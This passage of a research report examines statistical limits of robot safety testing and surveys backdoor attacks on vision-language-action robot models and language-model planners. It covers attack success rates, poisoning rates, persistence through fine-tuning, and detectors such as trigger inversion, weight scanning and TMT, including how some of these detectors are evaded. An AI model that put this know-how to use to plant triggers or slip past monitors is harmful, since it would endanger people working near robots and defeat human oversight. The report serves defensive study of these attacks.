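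Aviation sets far stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. Butler and Finelli treated the software as a black box, testing only its inputs and outputs, so their argument applies unchanged to a neural network.

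*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, makes the same calculation for self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes more miles, so for injuries and ordinary crashes, which are much more common than deaths, a few million miles without one would be enough.

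### How many trials researchers run

Published robot evaluations fall well short of these numbers, partly because they have a different purpose. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports 1,800 unusually careful trials on real robots. The operators did not know which controller they were testing, the order was random, and an image overlay helped them set up each scene the same way for every controller. The team wanted to find out whether training on many tasks makes a controller better, so it chose tasks hard enough for about half of the attempts to fail.

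The 1,800 trials were divided among tasks, controllers and conditions, leaving 50 per combination. *RoboArena* (2025) likewise ranks seven controllers using more than 600 side-by-side comparisons on real robots, but does not try to establish how rarely any of them fails. The table shows the highest failure rate that would still be plausible if every trial in a set of this size had succeeded. In these studies, there were usually some failures.

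| Clean trials | Failure rate still plausible | A study with sets of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | *Mask World Model*, per task and change |
| 50 | 6% | TRI LBM Team, real robots |
| 200 | 1.5% | TRI LBM Team, simulation |
| 500 | 0.6% | Cui and colleagues, per condition |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | None of these |

People also have to judge whether each trial succeeded. When a second group at the Toyota Research Institute rechecked about a quarter of the real-world runs, they disagreed with the original verdict in 2.31% of cases. That much disagreement hardly affects a comparison between controllers that succeed half of the time, but it would be too much to reliably show a failure rate below 1%.

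### What the rule takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred runs on one afternoon, with the tray in the same spot under the same lamp, are closer to a single trial repeated 300 times, as the clustered errors in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest. The TRI team stated the independence assumption and varied the starting conditions to meet it. Robots in a fleet raise the same problem, because a hundred arms running controllers with identical weights will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation.

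The test conditions must also resemble those of use. The carrot robot's record in familiar conditions was sound evidence only of how it would behave in those conditions. A vendor's test hall tends to be tidier and better lit than a customer's workshop, and nobody can sample in advance how the workshop will later change, for example with a new lamp or gloves left in the bin.

Finally, the controller has to stay the same throughout, because further training can make earlier test results a poor guide to its behaviour. In the Toyota study, the team took a model that could do many tasks and trained it further on individual ones, which generally improved it. But on a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the specialised version did much worse than the general model it came from. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. The freezing disappeared when the team deliberately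 altered the test conditions.

Strictly speaking, every update to the weights resets n to zero. A vendor that updated a fleet of 100 robots every week would collect 16,800 hours per version and could never show a failure rate below one per 5,600 hours. The older record still has some value, because most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged, but using it to bound the new version's failure rate requires an assumption about how much has changed. An engineer can check how much a written program has changed by comparing the two versions line by line, but this is harder for a retrained network because nearly every weight may differ slightly.

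Butler and Finelli studied an early form of this problem. Developers test a program until it fails, repair it, and estimate the latest version's reliability by extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate had dropped steadily with each repair. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the last bug that had to be fixed before the program met the aviation target would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

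### Fleets, simulations and searches

The most obvious good reply to this pessimism is that successful products accumulate hours quickly. Ten thousand robots running day and night would log 3 million hours in 12.5 days. But by then 10,000 robots are already working among people, so the evidence comes too late for the first buyers. It helps later buyers if the vendor records failures honestly and publishes them. A cautious vendor can start by keeping the robots behind barriers, then relax this restriction as the hours add up.

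Simulation allows many more trials before anyone is at risk. Cui and colleagues ran 881,500 simulated episodes, more than any laboratory could run with real arms, and a program judged each one. However, the resulting bound holds only for the simulated world. In tests at the Toyota Research Institute, every controller did better on two tasks with real robots than in simulation. The simulator's time limit probably explains one of these results, because it cut off attempts that would eventually have succeeded. The team could not yet explain the other, on a task that involved placing a kiwi in the middle of a table. Simulation was too pessimistic in both cases, but it might be too optimistic about other events, such as a sleeve catching on a gripper.

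Instead of sampling conditions at random, a tester can search for those that make the robot fail. *RoboLab* (2026) varied camera positions, object positions, textures and light in simulation, then used the successful runs to infer which conditions success required. Lighting mattered little, but the wrist camera often had to stay very close to its normal position. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), covering the wrist camera cut π0.5's success to 2%, while covering the overview camera left it at 20%. Such findings are more useful to an installer than another thousand uneventful runs, because she can bolt the wrist camera down and check it every morning.

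Searches of this kind are the best way to show that a controller is unsafe, but they are less useful for showing that it is safe. The rule of three does not apply to a search that finds nothing, because the tester chose the conditions instead of sampling them from daily use. The value of such a result depends on whether the search covered the changes that matter, and researchers discovered several of those only when they thought to include them in the 2026 benchmarks.

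### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence that operating experience can establish safety comes from robotaxis. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. By the company's figures, the cars had about 3 of these most serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

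Waymo publishes these numbers itself, but its crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the analysis. Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed. For serious injuries, the human figures include only crashes that police recorded, with no correction for unreported ones, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

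Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic still holds. Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles, and it collected them after putting the cars on the road. Waymo describes this record as a retrospective check and uses separate methods to decide whether the cars are ready. The published comparison also does not separate deaths from serious injuries. Even with no deaths, the mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers.

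Counting incidents over a long period works for one vendor's machine doing one job, but a company buying a general-purpose robot lacks much of what made that counting possible. Waymo's cars all drive, and Quartz notes that they do so only on urban roads mapped in advance. The bin-to-tray arm's model might sort screws this month and hand tools to people the next, and its hours sorting screws would be almost no evidence of how safely it hands over tools. Waymo could also compare its cars with human drivers, because police records and traffic counts give a human crash rate per mile. No similar statistics exist for how often workers drop parts on colleagues' feet per million hours, and a robot maker may have no obligation to report when its machines drop things.

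## Backdoors in robot models

A controller can pass a long series of trials and still have a backdoor. Suppose somebody has trained the bin-to-tray arm to open its gripper at the sight of a certain yellow glove, and the glove would appear by chance in one trial out of 10,000. A series of 300 trials has about a 3% chance of including the glove.

### What makes something a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody deliberately trained a model to perform when a trigger is present. The trigger may be an object, a phrase, a position or an event. The model performs normally when the trigger is absent, so users have no reason to suspect anything.

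Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, express this as two conditions. Let f be the model, x an ordinary input and y the correct output. Let x ⊕ τ be the same input with the trigger τ added, and y* the output that the attacker wants. Then

P[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ σ and P[f(x ⊕ τ) = y*] ≥ γ.

σ is the highest error rate on ordinary inputs that the attacker will accept, and γ is the lowest acceptable attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the planted behaviour occurs. With σ = 0.03 and γ = 0.9, the arm would fail on at most 3% of parts in normal use and open its gripper at least 90% of the time when the glove appears. A buyer who measures the error rate on ordinary inputs, however carefully, learns nothing about the attack success rate.

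Software vulnerabilities and remote-access channels resemble backdoors. A software vulnerability is a mistake in program code that lets an intruder do something the programmers never intended, but nobody planted it. A remote-access channel is a connection that lets somebody send the robot commands and decide on the spot what it should do, whereas a backdoor can produce only behaviour that somebody trained into the weights beforehand.

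An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and look for an image or wording that confuses the trained model. Li and colleagues printed such an image and placed it in front of a real robot arm, which then failed its task in 42.5% of trials. They argue that backdoors are better suited to precise manipulation, because training can teach a model a new behaviour.

Accidental quirks are the hardest case to distinguish from backdoors. If the workers with yellow gloves in the demonstrations always happened to be taking a part from the gripper, the network might learn to open the gripper whenever it detects a yellow glove. This behaviour would look exactly like a planted backdoor, and the weights contain no record of anyone's intentions. A tester who discovers it has found a danger, but she needs other evidence, such as the training data or the developer's correspondence, to show that somebody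 planted it.

### An undisclosed service function

Suppose the arm's maker wants its technicians to help customers quickly, so it includes an undocumented function that makes the arm follow the maker's commands instead of the operator's when a certain message arrives over the network. Many security specialists would call this a backdoor. Here it is called a remote-access channel because it is a rule in program code, which reverse engineers could find as they found the locks in the Newag trains.

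Suppose the maker instead trains the network to fold the arm into a service position when a technician holds up a printed card. This has all three parts of a backdoor, although the maker meant no harm. The definition does not require harmful intent because anyone with a copy of the card could stop production, and an arm that folds up while somebody is leaning over it is dangerous whatever the maker's motive. Once the buyer knows about the card from the manual, the folding is no longer a backdoor, because it is part of the normal performance that the buyer expects and can test.

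*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the starting position of a robot arm as a trigger and suggests a benign use for such triggers. Owners of robot data could plant them to identify models trained on their recordings, by putting a suspect robot into the secret position and watching for the planted behaviour. In the paper's tests, this procedure ranked the correct position first among the candidates 97.3% of the time. A company that bought a robot trained on such data would have a machine with an undisclosed trigger, which its vendor might not know about either.

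### Who could plant one

Planting a backdoor requires influence over the weights, directly or through the training data. A data contributor needs the least access. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model and has no access to the training process, but can publish a dataset that developers will use. Some of its demonstrations are poisoned, meaning they show the trigger together with the movement the attacker wants. This attacker also has the least control, since the developer may discard the demonstrations or mix them with so many others that they have little effect.

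A base-model developer controls every weight until the model's release. Customers then train the model further on their own data, so a backdoor planted by the developer has to survive changes that the developer cannot see or influence.

A company that further trains a robot model for a customer has access to the weights, the data and the training procedure. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes an attacker in this position. Training a large model is expensive, so small firms may hire an outside provider, and they can observe little of what the provider does.

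A robot maker that does the last round of training could plant a backdoor in the model. Hiding a rule in the firmware would be less work and more reliable, but investigators could read the rule once they found it. A backdoor in the model would be easier to conceal, because the maker could pass off the planted movement as an ordinary mistake by the network.

Finally, an intruder might replace the weights during an update. The intruder needs write access to the vendor's server or the robot's storage, and a set of altered weights prepared in advance. If the vendor published the hash of the genuine file through a separate channel, the buyer can detect the swap. A matching hash does not rule out a backdoor introduced during the vendor's training.

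The attacker also needs the trigger to appear at the right time. If the trigger is a mug, anyone with access to the room can leave it on a table, even a worker who doesn't know its effect. If it is a phrase, someone has to get it into the robot's instructions. Guo and colleagues assume a dishonest maintenance technician, whose normal work includes setting the arm's joints. A remote attacker might choose a common object to avoid needing an accomplice, but a common object is also more likely to appear during testing.

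### Simulated attacks

In some experiments on robot backdoors, an attack succeeds if the robot fails its task. In others, the robot must do what the attacker chose, which is harder because the model must carry out a new task correctly.

*BadVLA* belongs to the first kind. Its researchers planted backdoors in versions of OpenVLA and tested them on the simulated LIBERO tasks. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. They calculated the attack success rate as

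ASR = (1 − Sₜ/S′ₜ) × (Sₙ/S′ₙ), with a maximum of 1.

Sₜ and Sₙ are the backdoored model's task success rates with and without the trigger, and S′ₜ and S′ₙ are the same rates for a clean model. On one group of long tasks, the clean model succeeded 96.7% of the time with or without the pixel block. The backdoored model succeeded 95.0% of the time without the block and 0% of the time with it, so its attack success rate was 1 × 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%.

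Averaged over four groups of tasks, the rate was 98.3% for the block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick. Without a trigger, the backdoored models still completed between 93% and 100% of their tasks. The paper does not state the number of test runs. The arm usually began along its normal path and gradually drifted off it, which an onlooker could easily mistake for clumsiness. These rates show reliable failure, but not that an attacker could direct the arm to a chosen place.

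GoBA, an attack by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, trains a robot model to pursue a goal chosen by the attacker. The trigger was a box with a toxic-material label. When the box was in view, the robot was meant to ignore its instruction, pick up the box and put it on the right side of the table. One in ten training demonstrations was poisoned. With the box in view, both π0 and OpenVLA failed their instructed tasks almost every time. π0 achieved the attacker's goal in 97.0% of runs on average, but OpenVLA did so in only 58.4%, often because it reached for the box but failed to grasp it or put it in the right place. Without the trigger, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean models, or slightly better.

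The trigger object mattered because the robot had to handle it. In a separate test with OpenVLA and a knife as the trigger, the arm achieved the goal in 25.6% of runs and tried without success in another 59.0%. A backdoored robot is limited by the same clumsiness as one without a backdoor, but a failed attempt to pick up a knife may be no safer for people nearby than a successful one.

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that makes a robot perform a single action, opening its gripper, so that it drops whatever it is carrying. The trigger, a red circle in the top left corner of the camera image, appeared just after the arm had lifted an object. Over 200 simulated episodes per setting, the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second in 98.67% to 99.83% of cases. The model kept about 99% of its normal success rate.

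This backdoor depended heavily on the circle's position. Changing its shape, size or transparency made almost no difference, but moving it to the centre of the image reduced the attack success rate from 99.5% to 0.5% for the model with only a visual trigger. The circle was also added to the image itself. An attacker could not reproduce it with a red sticker on the table, because the sticker would move across the image whenever the camera moved.

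Li and colleagues set a stricter test with BackdoorVLA, the attack they introduced alongside their AttackVLA benchmark. When a popcorn container was in view and the instruction included the word "magic", the robot had to carry out a complete sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. It did so in 75% of runs with OpenVLA, 52% with SpatialVLA (another open model) and 48% with π0-fast, a variant of π0. The average fell to 28% on the group of long and varied tasks. On the same benchmark, *BadVLA* had success rates above 98% on all three models, so making a robot fail was much easier than controlling it.

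### Attacks on physical robots

The results on real arms are less uniform. In the table, "instructed task failed" and "attacker's action achieved" refer to trials with the trigger, and a dash marks a figure the researchers did not report.

| Study | Model | Trigger | Trials | Instructed task failed | Attacker's action achieved | Success without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Five models | Arm's starting position | 100 per task | 90–98% | Not attempted | 79–97% |
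| Xu and colleagues | π0-fast | Blue cube | 200 | – | 20% | – |
| Li and colleagues | π0-fast | Blue cube and "magic" | 200 | – | 50% | 60% |
| Huang and colleagues | π0.5 | Extra blue cup | 80 | 90% | 57.5% | 60% |

Guo and colleagues obtained the highest rates, using a low-cost arm and five tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. Without the trigger, their backdoored models succeeded at most 3.7 percentage points less often than clean ones. A practical advantage of their method is that the robot's starting joint angles do not depend on the lighting or the camera. When they tried the *BadVLA* method on the same tasks, 54% to 76% of triggered trials failed. But the planted behaviour was only failure, and some models often failed anyway. ACT failed about a fifth of its trials even when clean, so some failures in triggered trials may not have been due to the trigger.

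DropVLA's rate fell from almost 100% in simulation to 20% on a real arm. The camera's view changed as the arm moved, so the trigger, a stationary blue cube, kept shifting within the image. Xu and colleagues note that this is consistent with the effect of moving the red circle in simulation. Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, also report 20% for this attack under its earlier name, TabVLA. The two figures probably come from the same experiment, so they should not count as independent evidence.

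In the physical test of BackdoorVLA, the robot succeeded half the time in moving a piece of fried chicken to the destination the attacker had chosen, either a plate or a rubbish bin. Without the trigger, the model's success rate was only 60%. It is unclear whether the backdoor had damaged the model's normal performance, because there is no figure for a clean model on the same arm.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a clean π0.5 model with a backdoored one. The clean model completed 62.5% of its tasks and the backdoored one 60%. When an extra blue cup was on the table, the backdoor was meant to make the robot ignore its instruction and put the cup on a white plate. The robot did so in 46 of 80 trials and failed the instructed task in 72 of 80. This success rate is poor for an attacker who needs a precise result on one occasion, but high enough to be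 a serious problem for a company whose robots work near people.

*TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, demonstrates a GoBA backdoor on a physical robot instructed to put a carrot in a pot. When an eggplant is also in the scene, the robot picks up a knife and moves it toward the middle of the workspace. The paper gives no success rate for this demonstration, so it shows that the behaviour is possible on real hardware but not how reliably it occurs.

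### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers usually report poisoned data as a poisoning rate, the share of demonstrations that are poisoned. GoBA and State Backdoor used 10%, and the physical tests of DropVLA and BackdoorVLA used 4%. Much less was enough in DropVLA's simulated experiments, where the lowest rate was 0.31%, or one or two of 432 demonstrations.

In a 2026 experiment, Huang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 1%, which meant two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each task on the real arm. In simulation, they ran 500 triggered episodes for each combination of model and task group, and the robot completed the attacker's task in an average of 78.2% of episodes. Success on normal tasks was about four percentage points below published figures for clean models.

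This result assumes an attacker who can see the model's weights and control its further training, so the 1% figure applies better to a dishonest training company than to a dishonest data supplier. The researchers also adapted GoBA and BackdoorVLA to the same 1% of poisoned data. The better of the two reached the attacker's goal in only 15.5% of runs on average, but both made the instructed task fail in roughly 70% to 94% of runs, depending on the model. A supplier who controlled 1% of the demonstrations could therefore probably disrupt the robot, but would have much more trouble steering it toward a chosen goal.

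A percentage may also be the wrong measure for large datasets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish, whatever their size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. This suggests that adding clean data dilutes a backdoor less than one might expect.

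The robot experiments described here do not test whether this also holds for VLAs. The answer matters a great deal for shared datasets. The 481 community datasets used to train SmolVLA contain an average of about 48 recordings each, or 0.2% of the total. An average contributor's share would be slightly below the lowest poisoning rate that DropVLA tested, but 48 recordings might be more than enough if the number matters rather than the percentage. The comparison is rough, because DropVLA's one or two poisoned recordings belonged to a small set of similar tasks, and its trigger always appeared in the same corner of the image.

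More poisoned data did not always make an attack stronger. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 2% to 4%, BackdoorVLA's average success on OpenVLA rose from 61% to 75%, but raising the rate to 10% left success near 75%. On π0-fast, average success fell slightly when the rate rose from 4% to 10%.

### Whether a buyer's own training removes a backdoor

A backdoor in a base model may survive when a buyer trains the model further on clean demonstrations. This training changes the weights and does not reward the planted behaviour, but if the trigger never appears in the new demonstrations, the training does not directly penalise the behaviour either.

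*BadVLA* reports that after its backdoored models were trained on other groups of LIBERO tasks, the attack succeeded on those tasks 71% to 100% of the time. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that after ordinary clean training by a simulated buyer, *BadVLA*'s attack success rate was only 31.7% on LIBERO and 36.6% on a real arm. It objects that the *BadVLA* method relies on the attacker influencing the buyer's training, which a base-model developer normally cannot do.

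Zhou, Wei and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive further training by the buyer. They compared models before and after such training and found that the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts most affected, such as the one that produces actions. They planted their backdoor in the parts that barely changed and used everyday objects, such as a blue mug, as triggers. After the buyer's training, the attack success rate was 95.3% on LIBERO and 79.8% on a real arm. This rate, the same measure that *BadVLA* uses, shows that the robot failed its task, not that it reached a goal the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the backdoored model completed 95.0% of its LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.4% for a clean model.

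Longer training weakens some backdoors. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, 5,000 more training steps on clean data reduced the attacker's success from 86.4% to 73.4%. Normal success also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop in attack success probably came from the robot becoming worse overall. Guo and colleagues found that the planted response to the starting position remained easy to detect after a little further training, then gradually faded.

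Further training is therefore an unreliable way to remove a backdoor, especially if its designer expected such training. Some projects, such as ScaleVLA, leave the base model unchanged and train only the part that produces actions. Any backdoor planted in the base model would remain, although it is an open question whether a new action network would turn it into the movement the attacker intended.

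### Evidence from laboratories only

All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers planted the backdoor in their own copy of a model and presented the trigger themselves. None of these papers cites a backdoor in a deployed robot's model.

The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because a successful backdoor leaves normal performance intact and gives the robot's owner no obvious reason to look for it. Specialists examined the Newag trains only after several had stopped running, and they could read the code they found. An engineer who saw a robot arm drop a part when a blue cup was on the table would more likely blame the lighting and retrain the model than look for a backdoor.

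There are also reasons to doubt that such backdoors are common. Attacks with a chosen goal worked in 20% to 57.5% of trials on real robot arms, and an attacker usually could not rehearse in the buyer's building. A maker that can update its robots remotely could send a harmful command when it wanted to, without preparing the model years earlier. The experiments do not show how often anyone plants a backdoor.

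## Finding and removing a backdoor

If a trigger turns up in a share q of trials, the chance that at least one of n trials includes it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the yellow glove appears in one trial out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. This is the rule of three, applied to the trigger instead of a failure. But the attacker chooses this frequency, q, and can make it so low that no practical number of trials would help.

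Suppose the trigger is a phrase of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000⁶, or 10²⁴, such phrases. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about 30 billion years to try them all, more than twice the age of the universe.

This calculation assumes that only the exact phrase works, which is often untrue. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful responses in backdoored language models. If any of 100 related words would work in each of the six positions, the tester has to try only one word from each of 100 groups. That leaves 100⁶, or 10¹², phrases, which the same computer could test in under 12 days. The search is then no longer hopeless, although a VLA needs far more than a millionth of a second per test.

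Some backdoors need a close match to the trigger. DropVLA's red circle almost stopped working when it moved to the centre of the image, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that attackers can train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known controller that behaved differently under test was the engine software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using software that detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. During a laboratory test, a car stands on rollers and nobody turns the wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully only when the readings matched a test, and on the road the cars emitted up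 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, which revealed a problem that more laboratory tests would not have. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW stayed mostly within it. The measurements did not show why the Volkswagens emitted so much. Volkswagen admitted to the software more than a year later, after regulators had threatened not to approve its next models.

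Robot buyers can copy this method by measuring a robot in their own workshop without telling the vendor when. That would expose a controller that behaves well only in a test hall. A few drives were enough to expose Volkswagen's cars because they misbehaved on almost every journey, but a robot with a rare trigger behaves normally in the workshop too.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Instead of guessing triggers, an engineer can compute one from the model, a method called trigger inversion. Suppose she suspects that some object makes the bin-to-tray arm open its gripper. She takes a set of ordinary images x, adds the same patch τ to each, and has a program adjust the patch to minimise

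the average of L(f(x ⊕ τ), y*) + λ · size(τ).

Here f is the model and y* is the movement that opens the gripper. L measures how far the model's output is from y*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large patches. The network's computations are arithmetic, so the program can calculate which change to each pixel brings the output closer to y*. If a small patch makes the model open the gripper for nearly every image, the engineer has reason to suspect a backdoor.

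But she has to guess y* first, and a robot can make many harmful movements. The program may also find weaknesses in clean models. The US intelligence research agency IARPA encountered this problem in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 and had teams compete to detect backdoors in models they had not seen before. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in these contests, especially for larger models. But they also found that clean models repeatedly set off false alarms because of "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model has picked up by accident, such as associating cows with grass.

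A reconstructed trigger may also be hard to recognise. Some of the programme's researchers entered a 2024 competition to reconstruct triggers planted in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify the results from eight options. In the researchers' entry, which came second, 88% recognised a sandwich and 85% a fork, but only 3% recognised an apple, which is worse than guessing. An engineer with a picture as unclear as that apple would not know which object to keep away from the robot.

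The detectors worked best on reliable backdoors. Four of them perfectly separated clean language models from models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Performance dropped much less in a contest with question-answering models. The drop is still a concern for robots, because backdoors meant to produce a goal chosen by the attacker have been unreliable on real robot arms.

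### Scanning weights for planted words

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes the research behind a scanner for open-weight language models. Language models memorise some of their training examples, so the scanner has the suspect model generate text that may contain fragments of the poisoned ones. It looks for recurring strings, then ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the internal weighting of words against each other. Users don't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour beforehand.

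According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarm on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be 20%. The scanner is also designed mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

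A buyer could use such a scanner on a robot's planner if the planner outputs text. A VLA outputs movements, so sampling its outputs would not produce a memorised picture of a yellow glove.

A different method does not run the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts with the weights W of a model that somebody has trained further and subtracts the weights of the trusted base model:

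ΔW = W − W_base.

For each of the roughly 50,000 words and word fragments in the vocabulary, a program calculates a score s that measures how strongly this change acts on it. The raw scores are nearly useless, because all further training of one base model tends to favour the same words. Khilar therefore computes the same scores for a few clean models and converts s into

z = (s − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the average and the standard deviation of that word's score among the clean models. The word with the highest z is the suspect. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger".

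This method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, on two language models with fewer than 400 million weights each. It failed completely against an attacker who knew the test and trained the model to pass it, and the backdoor still worked every time. The method may also struggle with larger models. Khilar cites work on classifying poisoned models from their weights in which accuracy fell from perfect at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, the size of OpenVLA, where guessing would score 0.5. The method also requires a trusted base model, so it can't help a buyer who suspects the base model's developer.

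### Reading activations while the model runs

A network's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, can reveal that a trigger is present even if nobody has reconstructed it. Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 backdoored language models to recognise when the planted behaviour was active. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. The average fell to 0.865 when the planted response could come anywhere after the trigger, not just immediately.

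The researchers trained these probes on inputs that contained the trigger, which a buyer would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, some trained on general contrasting examples without the trigger, that scored above 0.99 on deliberately backdoored language models. It cautions that the same signal may not appear in a different family of models or in a backdoor that its designer trained against a known probe.

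### Monitoring a VLA with TMT

*TMT*, from October 2026, applies this idea to robots. The defender needs access to the VLA's activations and a set of recorded runs without a trigger, but doesn't need a clean copy of the model or examples of the attack. Detection is hard because an unfamiliar task also changes the activations, and the detector has to distinguish that change from one caused by a trigger.

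TMT makes two checks in every cycle, before the VLA's next chunk of movements. One network has learned what the lists of numbers that enter the VLA's main network normally look like, and scores how unusual the current ones are. Another has learned how the lists normally change between neighbouring layers. If H_ℓ stands for the lists at layer ℓ, it predicts

Δ_ℓ = (H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ)/σ_ℓ,

where σ_ℓ adjusts for the usual size of the change at that layer. A large prediction error suggests that the VLA is processing the scene abnormally. TMT raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

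The researchers tested TMT against three of the attacks described earlier, using a version of OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks. They trained the detector on runs from three tasks and tested it on the other seven. For comparison, they also trained it on runs from all ten.

| Attack | Detected, new tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Detected, familiar tasks | False alarms, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
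| BadVLA | 100% | 0.57% | 100% | 1.6% |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 8.57% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 100% | 1.25% |

On new tasks, TMT caught at least as many triggered runs as any other method compared, although two others also caught every BadVLA run. For DropVLA, the next best detector caught 26% of the triggered runs. But with TMT's false-alarm rate of 8.57%, if the trigger appeared in one run out of 10,000, an operator would get roughly 1,000 false alarms for every real one and would probably switch the detector off. The false-alarm rate depends on the model. With π0.5, TMT raised no false alarms and detected 87.67% of GoBA runs.

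Alarms also have to come in time. TMT detected GoBA almost immediately, but took an average of 5.68 cycles to detect DropVLA, which makes the gripper open. By then, the robot may already have dropped what it was holding.

A more basic limitation is that TMT uses an earlier incident to choose which layer to monitor, so the check on incoming numbers must first flag a triggered run on a familiar task. That check alone caught only 0.57% of GoBA runs on new tasks, so most of TMT's success on new tasks depends on the trigger having already appeared once.

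The test on a real arm covered only one attack, GoBA, on π0.5, with two tasks for training and two for testing, and 30 runs per test task. TMT detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms, but with at most 60 trigger-free runs, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be 5%. A simpler anomaly detector called RND did equally well on the real arm, although it had caught almost none of the GoBA runs on new tasks in simulation. The real-arm test was therefore probably too easy to show whether TMT's added complexity helps.

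Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) report in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* that some new backdoors in robot models largely escaped an anomaly detector, though other checks of the robot's behaviour still flagged them.

### Checking a planner's output

A defender can also judge what the model proposes to do without examining its internals. This is easiest with a planner that outputs readable steps. Researchers at Binghamton University have studied both the attack and a defence.

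*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on robot planners based on language models. When an instruction contained a made-up trigger word, the planner produced a harmful plan, such as having a kitchen robot cut a user's hand, in up to 100% of simulated tests. Without the word, it still planned ordinary tasks well. The researchers also demonstrated malicious behaviour on a physical mobile robot in a controlled laboratory. They planted as many as 20 trigger words in one planner, so a buyer who found and blocked one could not assume that no others remained.

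*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that requires no knowledge of the trigger. It uses a second, trusted language model as a judge. A program first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. The judge then examines the plan one step at a time, with a record of what the earlier steps have changed, and stops the robot if a step looks malicious. The record matters because a harmful plan may consist of steps that look harmless on their own. For example, a robot might pour detergent into a glass and later empty the glass into the coffee maker.

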